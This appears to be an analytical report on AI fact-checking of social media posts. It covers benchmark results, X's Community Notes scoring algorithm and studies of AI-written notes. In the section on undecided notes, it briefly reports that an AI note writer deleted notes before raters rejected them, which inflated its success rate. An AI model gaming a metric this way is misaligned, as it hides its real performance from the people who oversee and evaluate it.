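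Two labels are too few, though, for a claim that is accurate but leaves out something important. A fairer score would penalize large mistakes more than small ones. It would also give credit for answering "not enough information" when the evidence is missing, which PolitiFact's ratings don't allow because they have no such label. The six-label test is reasonable for a tool that assigns PolitiFact ratings, but it is much less informative about whether people should trust a chatbot's answer about a post.

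The scores are out of date because the newest models tested are from early 2025. Most of the claims were older than the test, so it provides little evidence of how accurate the models are on breaking news.

### Tests of newer models

Newer models still disagree with one another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), by researchers at the fact-checking company Lenz, Bocconi University and the American College of Sofia, tested five models with web search, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.5, on 1,000 claims from Lenz's users. The models had to rate each claim True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False, and could not decline. All five gave usable answers on 997 claims, and their ratings were not unanimous on 63% of those.

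That headline figure overstates how far the models disagreed. On 40% of the claims, the verdicts were only one step apart, such as True and Mostly True. They were at least two steps apart on 23%, and on 3% one model answered True and another False. All five models agreed on 54% of the claims that most of them rated True, but on only 5% of those that most rated Mostly True. People also find it harder to agree on the middle of the scale. When two people sorted 100 of Grok's answers for Wack and Warren, they agreed on 99% of those that both read as either true or false, but on only 84% when "mixed" and "declined" were also options.

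Lenz had no reference labels, so its researchers could not measure accuracy. But models that give different verdicts on a claim cannot all be right, so at most 77% of the individual answers could be correct, even if the most common verdict on every claim was the right one. The models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 on 76% of their answers. They could be well calibrated only if nearly all their mistakes were among the less confident answers, which is unlikely because a single model's confidence was a poor guide to whether the others would agree with it. Pooled confidence was more useful, since the five models agreed far more often on claims about which all of them were confident.

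NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false stories online, tested chatbots on questions with known answers. In July 2026, they asked six popular chatbots twice about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia had shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six chatbots rejected the premise.

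The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it was right from the start and reached the correct conclusion. One Meta AI answer failed because it repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers had given useful context and that people rarely ask such questions.

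NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary web search, which many people would otherwise use. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story. By that measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. This comparison is more useful than a score alone because it shows that an imperfect chatbot may still be a better place to start than a search engine.

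In January 2026, NewsGuard ran a similar test of 11 chatbots on 10 false claims. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

Every story in these two tests was false, so a program that answered "false" to everything would have got a perfect score on both. On the posts that people ask Grok about, roughly half of which are probably true, the same program would be wrong about half the time. It would have told everyone who asked that the Boston crowd was fake. Tests like these are useful for measuring how well a system resists propaganda, but they can't detect a system that rejects too many true claims.

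### Hard cases and everyday ones

The choice of cases also explains how two reports from the second half of 2026 could give such different impressions of AI fact-checking. In February, Full Fact's reporters began asking Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims they were checking, just before publishing their own articles. In August the charity reported 39 major errors from the first five months. Most of the models had accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window as real. Grok and ChatGPT had mistaken footage of a fire in Glasgow for one in Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT had attributed the footage to an Israeli news outlet and given it a date in 2024.

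These were hard cases. Full Fact had chosen the claims because they seemed worth debunking, and it asked about them before its own article was available to help. Of the 33 errors it listed from before publication, 27 concerned pictures or video. By contrast, only 5% of the requests to Grok that Wack and Warren studied were about whether an image or video was authentic, and about 90% were about whether a stated fact was true. Full Fact also did not report how many questions it had asked, so its total of 39 errors cannot be turned into an error rate.

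OpenAI objected that testing through the API did not reproduce what ordinary ChatGPT users see, and that giving the models links to posts instead of the image or video files had affected the results. Google complained that Full Fact had used out-of-date models. When Google tried the same claims on the Gemini website, it found that they were "consistently debunked". X did not reply.

OpenAI is right that the API and the public product can differ, but the product is not always better. Renault and colleagues found that Grok did better through the API than on X. The point about links is also fair, although a model that cannot access a picture should report that instead of labelling the picture genuine. Google's objection about the models' age applies to two of the three Gemini models but not to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also made several of the errors. Google's retest was easier than the original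 test because Gemini could presumably find Full Fact's articles by then. Full Fact's own retests show how much such articles can help, since all the models that had been wrong about the aircraft window answered correctly once the article was published. On other claims, some models repeated their mistakes, and Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani but wrongly denied that he was mayor of New York.

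DFRLab saw a similar effect with the airport video. Grok began citing the Community Note within about a minute after it appeared and used it 67 times to call the video fake, though a few answers still described the footage as real. A test run an hour later would have given Grok a much better score on the same video.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, gave a far more enthusiastic account in *Manual fact-checking is over* (November 2026). He had an AI agent of his own design check 82 photos from X overnight. The photos were a mix of real and fake, some with the right context and some without. He judged the checks "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do".

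His published examples are impressive. One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying a video game. The agent identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found that the Xbox edition came out in June 2005. It also found an interview suggesting that the two had not met until about 2009. It traced another picture, of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress, to a 2023 photograph from a film set that showed him in different clothes.

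Caulfield's photos were closer to what people see on X than Full Fact's claims were, and many were variations on pictures that somebody had already debunked. His agent also had much more time than a chatbot has for a public reply. He had spent about a month building it and had tuned it on a couple of hundred earlier items. All this makes good results more likely. For work that can wait overnight, his test may be a fairer measure of what AI can now do than a quick question to a chatbot.

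But Caulfield was judging his own system, and he gave no error rate. He published a few of his favourite checks and Full Fact published only mistakes, so neither account shows how often the system was right. He also wrote that the output "requires human validation". The 82 photos could still make a proper test if several fact-checkers who didn't help build the agent checked all of them without seeing its answers. They could then count its mistakes separately for real and fake photos, and for new photos and those that others had already debunked.

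## Agreement across political divides as the test for a note

Before showing a proposed note, X looks for cross-partisan agreement, meaning approval from raters who usually disagree with each other. It does not check whether the note is accurate.

A note can win a large majority of ratings without agreement across party lines. An early version of the programme recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. Suppose ninety left-leaning people rate a note helpful and ten right-leaning people rate it unhelpful. The note would pass with 90% approval, even though the two groups completely disagree about it.

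A note can pass this test without being neutral or true. A note that calls a politician's claim false supports one side of a dispute, but it can still pass if enough of that politician's supporters rate it helpful. A false note can also pass if people on both sides believe it, because the core algorithm uses only the ratings, not the note's text or sources.

In *Birdwatch* (2022), Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues at Twitter tested whether a bridging algorithm chose better notes than the 84% rule. They showed potentially misleading tweets to Twitter users from outside the programme, some with a note and some without. Notes that passed the 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, and notes that the bridging algorithm chose made them 41% less likely. However, the team had used this same survey to pick the algorithm, which tends to make the chosen algorithm look better than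 it is. In a later survey of 15,935 people, the algorithm's notes reduced agreement by about 26%, but that survey did not test the 84% rule again.

### How the algorithm scores a note

The algorithm predicts how each rater will rate each note, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. For rater u and note n, the formula is:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

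| Term | What it represents |
|---|---|
| μ | How readily raters in general call notes helpful |
| i_u | How much more or less generous this rater is than the others |
| i_n | How helpful the note seems after allowing for generosity and viewpoint |
| f_u·f_n | How well the rater's viewpoint (f_u) matches the note's (f_n) |

The rater factor f_u is the rater's position on an axis, and f_n is the note's position on the same axis. Their product is positive if the rater and note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, the algorithm learns whichever viewpoints best account for differences in how people vote. It is not given labels for who is on the left or the right.

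The algorithm finds the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on i_n is 0.15, five times the 0.03 penalty on f_n. The algorithm therefore attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can, and mostly the remaining support to the note itself.

Suppose that many raters call a note helpful, that all of them have a rater factor of 0.5, and that μ and i_u add up to 0.3 for each rater. The last two terms have to supply the remaining 0.7, and the combination with the smallest penalty is an i_n of about 0.31 and an f_n of about 0.78. Now suppose that half of these raters have a factor of −0.5 instead. Any f_n that raised the prediction for one half would lower it equally for the other half, so f_n stays at zero and i_n has to supply nearly all of the 0.7.

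A note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 to be labeled "helpful". The note with support from both sides easily meets this threshold, but the note with one-sided support does not. Notes that score −0.08 or lower are labeled "not helpful", and those in between are labeled "needs more ratings". Wojcik's team set these thresholds in 2022, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still uses them to reproduce X's scoring.

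A note that reaches 0.40 must also meet other conditions. For example, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), f_n must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and helpful ratings must outnumber unhelpful ones by a set margin. X has also added other scoring models, which can approve notes that the core model would not. In Laprevotte's approximate reconstruction of the core model, only 59.2% of the notes X had shown met both the 0.40 threshold and the limit on f_n.

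### The penalty for low exposure

The penalty on i_n also pulls every note's score towards zero, and the pull is strongest on notes with few ratings. Laprevotte writes this as:

i_n = r × k ÷ (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings, and r, the mean residual, is the average amount by which those ratings exceed what the other terms predict. The penalty has the same effect as starting every note with about nine extra ratings whose residual is zero.

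Take two notes that raters like equally, each with an r of 0.5. A note with 22 ratings scores about 0.36 and stays hidden, while one with 51 ratings scores about 0.43 and passes this gate. The formula also gives the number of ratings a note needs:

| Mean residual (r) | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.42 | 180 |
| 0.40 | No number is enough |

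The first few ratings of a note may come from an unusual group, so it is sensible to wait for more. But the number of ratings also depends on how many people see the note, which puts good notes on posts that few contributors see at a disadvantage. AI notes are at a disadvantage too, because they tend to receive fewer ratings.

Laprevotte found 529,847 notes that had met all the core model's main requirements except the 0.40 threshold. About a third of them had a high enough mean residual and needed only more ratings. Many will never get enough, since 44.3% of those at least 180 days old had received no further ratings from established raters after their first day.

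An extra "helpful" rating can lower a note's score. With 36 ratings and an r of 0.5, a note scores just over 0.400. If a very generous rater, for whom the other terms already predict 0.75, then rates it helpful, the new residual is only 0.25. If nothing else changes, the score drops to 0.397, below the threshold.

Laprevotte proposes judging a note by precedent instead. The new rule uses four numbers for each side of the political axis: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the centre. A note must have evidence at least as strong, on all eight numbers, as that of five notes X has already approved. It fails if any note X judged not helpful had evidence at least as strong as its own. It also needs a minimum of support, worth about eight typical ratings, and must still qualify if either side gains one imaginary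 rating of maximum opposition.

Laprevotte replayed this rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. It approved 105,019 of them, including 69,074 of the 91,670 that X had shown. It approved those shared notes a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X did. X had not shown the other 35,945. Laprevotte suggests running the rule alongside X's system and showing readers the notes that either one approves.

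Laprevotte judged the quality of the added notes by ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. They rated the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, about the same as the 86.5% for notes that only X had shown, but below the 90.8% for all the notes X had shown. Rechecking the added notes until their status locked would leave 22,351 of them, rated helpful 91.0% of the time.

These results suggest that X could show many more notes without annoying its users. They do not establish that the extra notes are accurate, because the random raters, too, were judging helpfulness. A replay also can't capture how showing a note earlier would change its later ratings.

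### Accurate notes, false notes and divided raters

A note can be accurate or false, and raters from the two camps can agree or split over it. The algorithm responds only to whether they agree:

| | Both camps approve | The camps split |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate note | Shown: most notes about COVID-19 vaccines | Hidden: corrections of a false rumour about votes in Los Angeles |
| False note | Shown: a note that wrongly disputes a true post | Hidden: notes defending the Los Angeles rumour |

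The best evidence that shown notes are accurate comes from medicine. UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* describes a study in which reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, checked notes about COVID-19 vaccines from December 2022 to December 2023. The sample contained 205 notes, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The reviewers judged 97.5% entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% (about one note) inaccurate.

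This is an impressive result, but it covers a narrow subject. Notes about COVID-19 vaccines made up 1.4% of the 45,783 notes the researchers collected. One of the researchers said the notes typically dealt with obvious misinformation. The study also predates AI note writers and does not measure how many accurate notes stayed hidden.

A rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026 prompted many such notes. On the night of 3 June, the Associated Press's automated feed added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates. Sixty seconds later it added the votes for a second group, which included the conservative Spencer Pratt. Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. But somebody took a screenshot between the updates, and posts claiming that Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes drew about 25 million views.

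Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, examined the response in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026). She found 60 proposed notes on 29 of the posts. Fifty-one debunked the claim, citing sources such as the county's official results. None of them reached helpful status, even though the Trump administration's prosecutor in Los Angeles had reviewed the records and called the claim false. The debunking notes had plenty of ratings, and NoteTracker, which separates neglected notes from deadlocked ones, classed nearly all of them as "No Consensus".

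Eight other notes supported the rumour, and none of those reached helpful status either, so raters kept both the false notes and the true ones from readers. One of X's AI-drafted Collaborative Notes at first confirmed what the screenshot showed without any check of the claim behind it, but was later corrected.

DiResta later built an AI note writer, which she describes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). The program monitors requests for notes about American elections, and several models sort the requests, draft corrections and check each other's work. She approves each note before raters see it. Finding evidence was harder than she had expected. Many state and local government sites block bots, and officials often answer rumours on social media, where the program may not be able to read their replies. It then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the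 same information.

Good evidence doesn't guarantee that a note will appear. DiResta reported in October that none of the Los Angeles notes, whether written by humans or AI, had passed the rating process. Better drafting would not have helped much if raters rejected the facts themselves. Laprevotte's rule probably would not have helped either, since it also requires support from both sides.

DiResta blames partisan raters, who in her view can veto a basic fact-check. Distrust of institutions may also play a part. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) added a second axis to X's core model and refitted it to 212.9 million ratings. This improved its predictions of ratings they had held back for testing. They interpret the new axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies, official statistics and mainstream news outlets.

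They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X had shown 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the second axis but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. Notes citing a county registrar could easily divide raters along this axis, though that is only a guess about the Los Angeles case. Adding the second axis to X's model would not by itself get more of the furthest notes shown, because their i_n was low with either one axis or two. Some of them may simply have been less helpful.

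Other counts also suggest that many accurate election notes never appear. The campaign group CCDH (2024) found that 74% of accurate notes on US election misinformation were never shown. Poynter (2024) examined 166 election posts from Election Day 2024 that had at least one heavily rated note. Fifty-five of the posts made a checkable claim, and 29% of those displayed a note. Both counts are two years old and cover a subject on which raters are especially divided. Still, they fit the intentions of the designers, Wojcik and colleagues, who preferred missing some good notes to showing bad ones.

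False notes that both camps approve are harder to study because the raters who might have exposed them did not object, but such notes do exist. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard told CJR that her organisation had definitely seen inaccurate Community Notes before the Boston case.

Wack and Warren provide a rough guide to how well raters filter out bad corrections. Contributors had written notes calling a post misleading on 10.0% of the posts that Grok judged true and 25.4% of those it judged false. Where such notes existed, one was shown on 15.5% of the "true" posts and 27.5% of the "false" ones. So raters favoured corrections of false posts, but a fair number of doubtful corrections were still shown. The comparison is imprecise because Grok made mistakes and some of the notes added context to an accurate post without disputing it.

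People across political divides can also agree on notes for posts that don't need a fact-check. In Poynter's sample, a third of the notes rated helpful were on posts without a checkable claim.

### Raters who coordinate or conform

Agreement is good evidence only if raters judge notes independently. People try to organise ratings, as they did in the Telegram appeals against the note about Jacqueline Kennedy. Andreou and Sirivianos cite simulations by Truong and colleagues in which small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared. In Laprevotte's simulations, adding the precedent rule to the core model made it harder for a few accounts to suppress a note but easier for them to get one shown.

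X has defences that studies of manipulation often leave out. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) focus on the core model but note that X also looks for groups of accounts that rate together. X can hold back a note provisionally rated helpful while it gathers more ratings. Attacks on a simplified model therefore reveal possible weaknesses, but not how often manipulation succeeds on X.

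Raters can also undermine the test without coordinating. Since September 2022, contributors have gained standing when their ratings match a note's final status and lost it when their ratings differ. New contributors need enough standing before they can write notes. This gives people in the smaller camp a reason to rate notes the way they expect the majority to.

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues looked for signs of this in *Auditing the Auditors* (2026). After the change, the share of raters in the minority camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and the camp's average position moved towards the centre. Among 1,202 people who were active both before and after, the correlation between their ratings and how well their viewpoints matched the notes fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial subjects also attracted fewer notes than other subjects.

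If these raters were conforming, some of the agreement that the algorithm detects comes from people guessing its result. But they may instead have become fairer, which would produce the same fall in correlation. Changes at Twitter may also have contributed. Musk bought the company that autumn, and in November it began displaying highly rated notes directly under posts, as R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* recounts. The study makes conformity plausible but doesn't rule out these other explanations.

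Alimohammadi and colleagues would stop rewarding raters for matching the result and instead give more weight to those whose ratings are predictable after accounting for their viewpoint and generosity. Someone who regularly disagreed with the majority could then keep their influence. In tests on past data, this method predicted unseen ratings better than X's algorithm did.

### Why platforms want agreement anyway

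The main defence of the agreement test is that a correction achieves little if readers reject it. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favoured one side. A note is harder to dismiss as partisan if people from both parties have approved it. DiResta has supported the idea since 2022 because she thinks a correction from the crowd can have legitimacy with people who distrust official sources.

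Twitter's early results support part of this defence. Wojcik and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in how much notes changed their agreement with a tweet. In a separate experiment on the live site, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. But nearly 80% of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

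It is also uncertain how much of the trust in notes comes from agreement across political divides. Laprevotte cites research by Drolsbach and colleagues, which found that people trust notes more than plain misinformation flags largely because notes explain what is wrong with a post. A professional fact-checker or an AI system can explain this without waiting for political opponents to agree.

de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, argue that the features that make Community Notes credible also limit it on polarizing subjects. That limit is useful when a dispute is mostly about opinion, because it stops one camp from presenting its view as a correction. It is much harder to defend for a vote count, where an official record can settle the matter and people who reject the record can still block the note.

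DiResta points out that in 2020, platforms would have checked a claim about suspicious ballots against the count and labelled the post if the claim failed. Many people dismissed those labels as biased, but readers at least saw them. She wants to keep Community Notes and use it alongside professional fact-checking.

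## How human raters judge AI-written notes

X sends AI-written notes to the same human raters as notes by people and scores both with the same algorithm, so researchers can compare how helpful raters find the two kinds. Helpfulness here means how favourably raters judge a note. They can tick reasons for a rating, such as "cites good sources" or "incorrect", but they don't have to open a link or look for evidence first. A helpful rating is therefore an opinion about a note, and none of the main studies of AI-written notes directly measured whether the notes were true.

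Ratings of AI-written notes may partly reflect contributors' views of AI. According to Miller and colleagues, the rating form identifies these notes in purple text, so contributors who dislike AI notes can mark them down for that reason alone.

The share of notes that X shows also depends on when the notes are written and which posts they are about. Suppose a person and an AI system write equally good notes on a viral post. The person writes early and gets 51 ratings. The AI system has to wait until enough users have questioned the post, and gets 22. Because the algorithm pulls scores towards zero when ratings are few, X may show only the person's note. The choice of posts can favour the AI system instead. If it writes only about posts many users have questioned, it will have a larger share of its notes shown than a person who also writes about obscure posts, even if its writing is no better.

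### A field trial on X

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tried to separate the quality of AI notes from these other influences. They built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post, one of xAI's Grok models searched the web and X for evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. Their instructions called for sources from the left, centre and right, and for a note that people with different viewpoints would find helpful. The system wrote no note for 29.0% of the posts because they did not seem misleading, and none for another 6.9% because it had too little evidence.

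It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People had written 1,332 notes on about half of the same posts. The two researchers left out notes by other AI writers and analysed 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors, whom they grouped by rater factor. They worked out what share of each note's ratings were "helpful" and averaged the shares:

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
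| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

All three groups preferred the AI notes on average, but raters on the left and right were 6.5 points apart on AI notes and only 0.6 points apart on human notes. This suggests that the AI notes appealed somewhat more to the left. It does not prove that a typical AI note was more divisive, because human notes that pleased only the left and others that pleased only the right could cancel out in the average.

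Simple averages also ignore the fact that some raters are harsher than others. Li and Bakker therefore used a mixed-effects model, which estimates the general effect of AI authorship while giving each note and each rater a baseline of its own. It predicts ratings on the same scale from 0 to 1 that X's algorithm uses. If f is the rater factor, negative on the left and positive on the right, the fitted model gives:

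AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

For a rater at the exact centre, f is zero and the advantage is 0.104, or about ten percentage points. The f² term reduces it towards both extremes, and the f term makes it fall faster on the right:

| Rater factor (f) | AI advantage |
|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | −0.17 |

The model predicts that right-leaning raters beyond about 0.55 prefer human notes. Its values at the far ends are less certain because the formula forces the advantage to follow a smooth curve. However, a version that sorted raters into three groups gave similar results, with AI notes ahead by 0.098 among neutral raters, 0.095 on the left and only 0.012 on the right. Li and Bakker concluded that AI notes did better across the political spectrum. The simple averages support this conclusion for the right much better than the model does.

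The AI notes' advantage among centrist raters persisted in other versions of the analysis. It was 0.096 when only posts with both kinds of note were included, and 0.105 after adjusting for how long after a note's creation each rating came. AI notes were longer than human notes, cited more links and contained slightly less abusive language, but adjusting for these and other features of the text lowered the advantage only to 0.088. The advantage was smallest, at 0.066, when the model gave each post, rather than each note, its own baseline.

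Some contributors rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71.0% of these comparisons, they gave the two notes the same rating. They preferred the AI note in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%. This is a fairer test than comparing different raters, and it shows a much smaller preference. However, a rater who has learned something from one note may judge the other differently.

To remove differences in exposure, the researchers kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, and ran X's scoring algorithm on those ratings. AI notes scored 0.21 on average and human notes 0.18. Adjusted for differences between posts, the gap was 0.019, which was statistically significant but small compared with the 0.40 a note needs to be shown. Because the test left only about eight ratings per note, few notes of either kind reached that threshold. The rates were 2.40% for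 AI notes and 1.89% for human notes, too close to tell apart.

The advantage also varied by subject and was largest on health and medicine (0.170) and on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience (0.145), where authoritative sources are easy to find. On AI-generated content it was 0.031, too small to distinguish from zero. The system had no specialised tools for detecting synthetic images or finding earlier copies of a picture.

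### Why two studies give opposite results

Although raters tended to prefer the AI notes, X showed only 13.07% of them in the trial, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. R Street, a Washington think tank, found the reverse when it counted notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X had shown 18.0% of 31,464 notes by AI writers and 8.9% of 392,451 notes by people. The gap was wider on politics, where X had shown 15.8% of the AI notes and 5.7% of the human notes.

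| Comparison | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| R Street: all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| R Street: only notes that got a decision | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Li and Bakker: all notes in the trial | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Li and Bakker: notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Li and Bakker: notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |

Timing explains much of the AI notes' poor results in the trial. On posts with both human and AI notes, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI note. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22. When the researchers compared notes written within an hour of each other, the AI notes' disadvantage almost disappeared, although only 190 AI notes met that condition. The disadvantage also disappeared among notes with at least 30 ratings, but that comparison is less reliable because a note may gather ratings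 partly because raters like it.

X's own scores for notes on the same post were also close. The AI note had the higher score in 52.3% of pairs, but in 46.4% when every post counted equally. Neither figure is clearly different from 50%.

The choice of posts probably explains much of R Street's result. X offers AI writers posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about anything. In the trial, X showed 18.02% of the notes people wrote on posts offered to AI writers, which is about twice the rate for human notes in general and almost exactly the rate R Street found for AI notes. The two studies cover different posts and partly different months, so the match may be a coincidence. But it suggests that AI writers would lose most of their lead if people wrote about the same posts.

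R Street's comparison also counts the 17.6% of human notes in which people marked the post as "not misleading", which could never have been shown. AI writers cannot submit such notes. Without them, X's rate for human notes rises from 8.9% to about 10.9%, still well below the AI rate.

The studies also covered different AI writers. Li and Bakker tested one, while R Street pooled 24 whose results varied widely. Among notes that got a decision, seven AI writers with more than 2,000 notes each all had success rates above 86%, but two with fewer notes had rates of only 31.6% and 46.2%. Li and Bakker's system, at 13.07%, ranked ahead of 84.7% of the people who wrote notes, even though people's notes on the same posts did better on average.

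AI writers wrote 13.9% of shown notes over the seven months covered by R Street's data, but their share soon grew. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of shown notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Any average for "AI notes" now depends heavily on how a few systems behave. According to Miller and colleagues, the same publication also found that AI writers had higher average and median success rates than human writers. That agrees with R Street, but it doesn't solve the problem of unequal posts.

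### What gets lost with the undecided notes

R Street put most weight on its figures of 88.8% and 68.5%, which it calculated by dividing the number of notes shown by the number either shown or judged not helpful. It chose this method so that a note would not count as a failure if hardly anyone had rated it. This is sensible, because most notes never get a decision. Laprevotte cites earlier research in which 91% of posts with a proposed note never had one shown.

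But the calculation covers only 20% of the AI notes and 13% of the human ones, and raters disagreed about many of the rest rather than ignoring them. If X shows ten of a writer's 100 notes, raters reject one and 89 end in deadlock, that writer's success rate is 91%. A second writer with 30 notes shown, ten rejected and 60 deadlocked has a rate of only 75%, despite putting three times as many notes in front of readers. A writer can also raise this rate by deleting notes before raters reject them. Miller and colleagues describe the Community Writer doing this by June 2026.

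Leaving out deadlocked notes also inflates R Street's forecast of what more ratings could achieve. R Street identified 7,040 AI notes that raters had neglected, and assumed they would be shown as often as each writer's notes that had reached a verdict. That would add 6,193 shown notes, more than doubling the total of 5,673. But R Street's figures imply that about 15,459 other AI notes stayed undecided because of political division. If those count as failures, X showed only 26% of the AI notes that had enough ratings. At that rate, rating the neglected notes would add about 1,800 shown notes, which is still a worthwhile gain because the AI systems have already written them.

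R Street also compared the ratings themselves, where the difference was much smaller. Raters called AI notes helpful 66.0% of the time and human notes 62.8% of the time. AI notes took 304 ratings for each note that X ended up showing, compared with 908 for human notes. The choice of posts may also explain part of that gap.

### Accurate notes that nobody needed

Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that they weren't needed. In R Street's data, this reason appeared in 50.6% of the unhelpful ratings on AI notes and 42.4% of those on human notes. Across posts that had both kinds of note, Li and Bakker found that it appeared in a per-post average of 36.6% of the critical ratings on AI notes and 25.7% of those on human notes.

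In most of R Street's examples, the AI took a post too literally. In one, it correctly explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. In another, it pointed out that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, when the post was about the discussion there, not the person's location. R Street estimated that contributors had spent about 6,900 hours rating AI notes as unnecessary, assuming 90 seconds per rating.

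Li and Bakker had tried to prevent such mistakes. Their system checked replies for signs that people were treating a post as a joke, and they instructed it to lean towards writing nothing when in doubt. It still wrote unnecessary notes and missed some useful ones. X later showed human-written notes on 7.76% of the posts the system had classed as not needing one, and on 12.22% of the posts where it had found too little evidence. People wrote notes on 94% of the sports posts in that second group, so the evidence was often available to someone who knew where to look.

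Raters preferred the tone and sources of the AI notes. In the trial's comparison of notes on the same posts, critical raters called AI notes argumentative or biased 15.4% of the time and human notes 22.3% of the time. Favourable raters praised the sources of AI notes 58.2% of the time and those of human notes 51.2% of the time. AI notes cited Reuters and the BBC more often than human notes did, and linked to posts on X less often. An outside service that scores news sites for reliability also rated the AI notes' sources somewhat higher, though it covered only 57.9% of their links and 38.4% of the links in human notes. The linked pages may still not support the note, as with the Boston draft.

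"Incorrect" is the reason closest to a judgment of accuracy. Critical raters in the trial chose it in 24.0% of their ratings of AI notes and 22.6% of their ratings of human notes, a difference that could easily be chance. R Street's figures were 31.9% and 31.6%. So raters did not see AI notes as more accurate, even though they found them better sourced and less biased. But raters may tick "incorrect" because they dislike a note's conclusion, and they will not tick it if a false note has convinced them.

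To find out whether AI or human notes are more accurate, researchers would need to check them against evidence, as the medical reviewers did for COVID-19 vaccine notes before X allowed AI writers. They could give specialists a random sample of AI and human notes on the same posts, including notes X never showed, without saying who wrote which. The specialists could judge separately whether each note was true, whether its links supported it and whether the post needed a note.

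### Notes that people help an AI to revise

Asking people to improve AI drafts might fix some of these weaknesses. X tries this with Collaborative Notes. De and colleagues analysed all of these notes up to 5 May 2026, covering 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

About 40% of the written suggestions challenged a claim, 21% were about Community Notes policy, such as whether the post needed a note, and 16% added or asked for context. Another 5% objected to AI notes in general. Almost half of all suggestions contained nothing that anyone could verify.

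A language model then compared each new version with the previous one to see which suggestions the system had used. The system adopted 37.7% of criticisms of sources and 31.3% of edits to wording or layout, but only 4% of objections to AI and 1.2% of personal or moral opinions. It also adopted suggestions with links or specific instructions more often than vague ones. A good editor would make roughly the same choices, but the researchers did not check whether the adopted changes made the notes more accurate.

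The final version of a note was, on average, more helpful than the first. Notes with more versions improved more, although their scores often went down as well as up. Human feedback may not explain all of the improvement, because the system readily replaces drafts with poor ratings, and some drafts get poor ratings by chance. The next version of such a draft will tend to score higher even if the changes don't make it better.

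To see which suggestions helped most, De and colleagues examined 285 revisions that had adopted at least one, and allowed for the earlier version's score. Three kinds of suggestion went with clear improvements:

| Adopted suggestion | Associated change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|
| Comment on Community Notes policy | +0.086 |
| Challenge to a claim | +0.085 |
| Edit to wording or layout | +0.081 |

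The system adopted criticism of sources more readily than any other kind of suggestion, but such criticism had no clear effect on the score, nor did including verifiable details in a suggestion. With only 285 revisions, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Better evidence may also make a note more accurate without making it more popular. Revisions improved less when a strongly partisan rater had made one of the suggestions, and more when a very active rater had.

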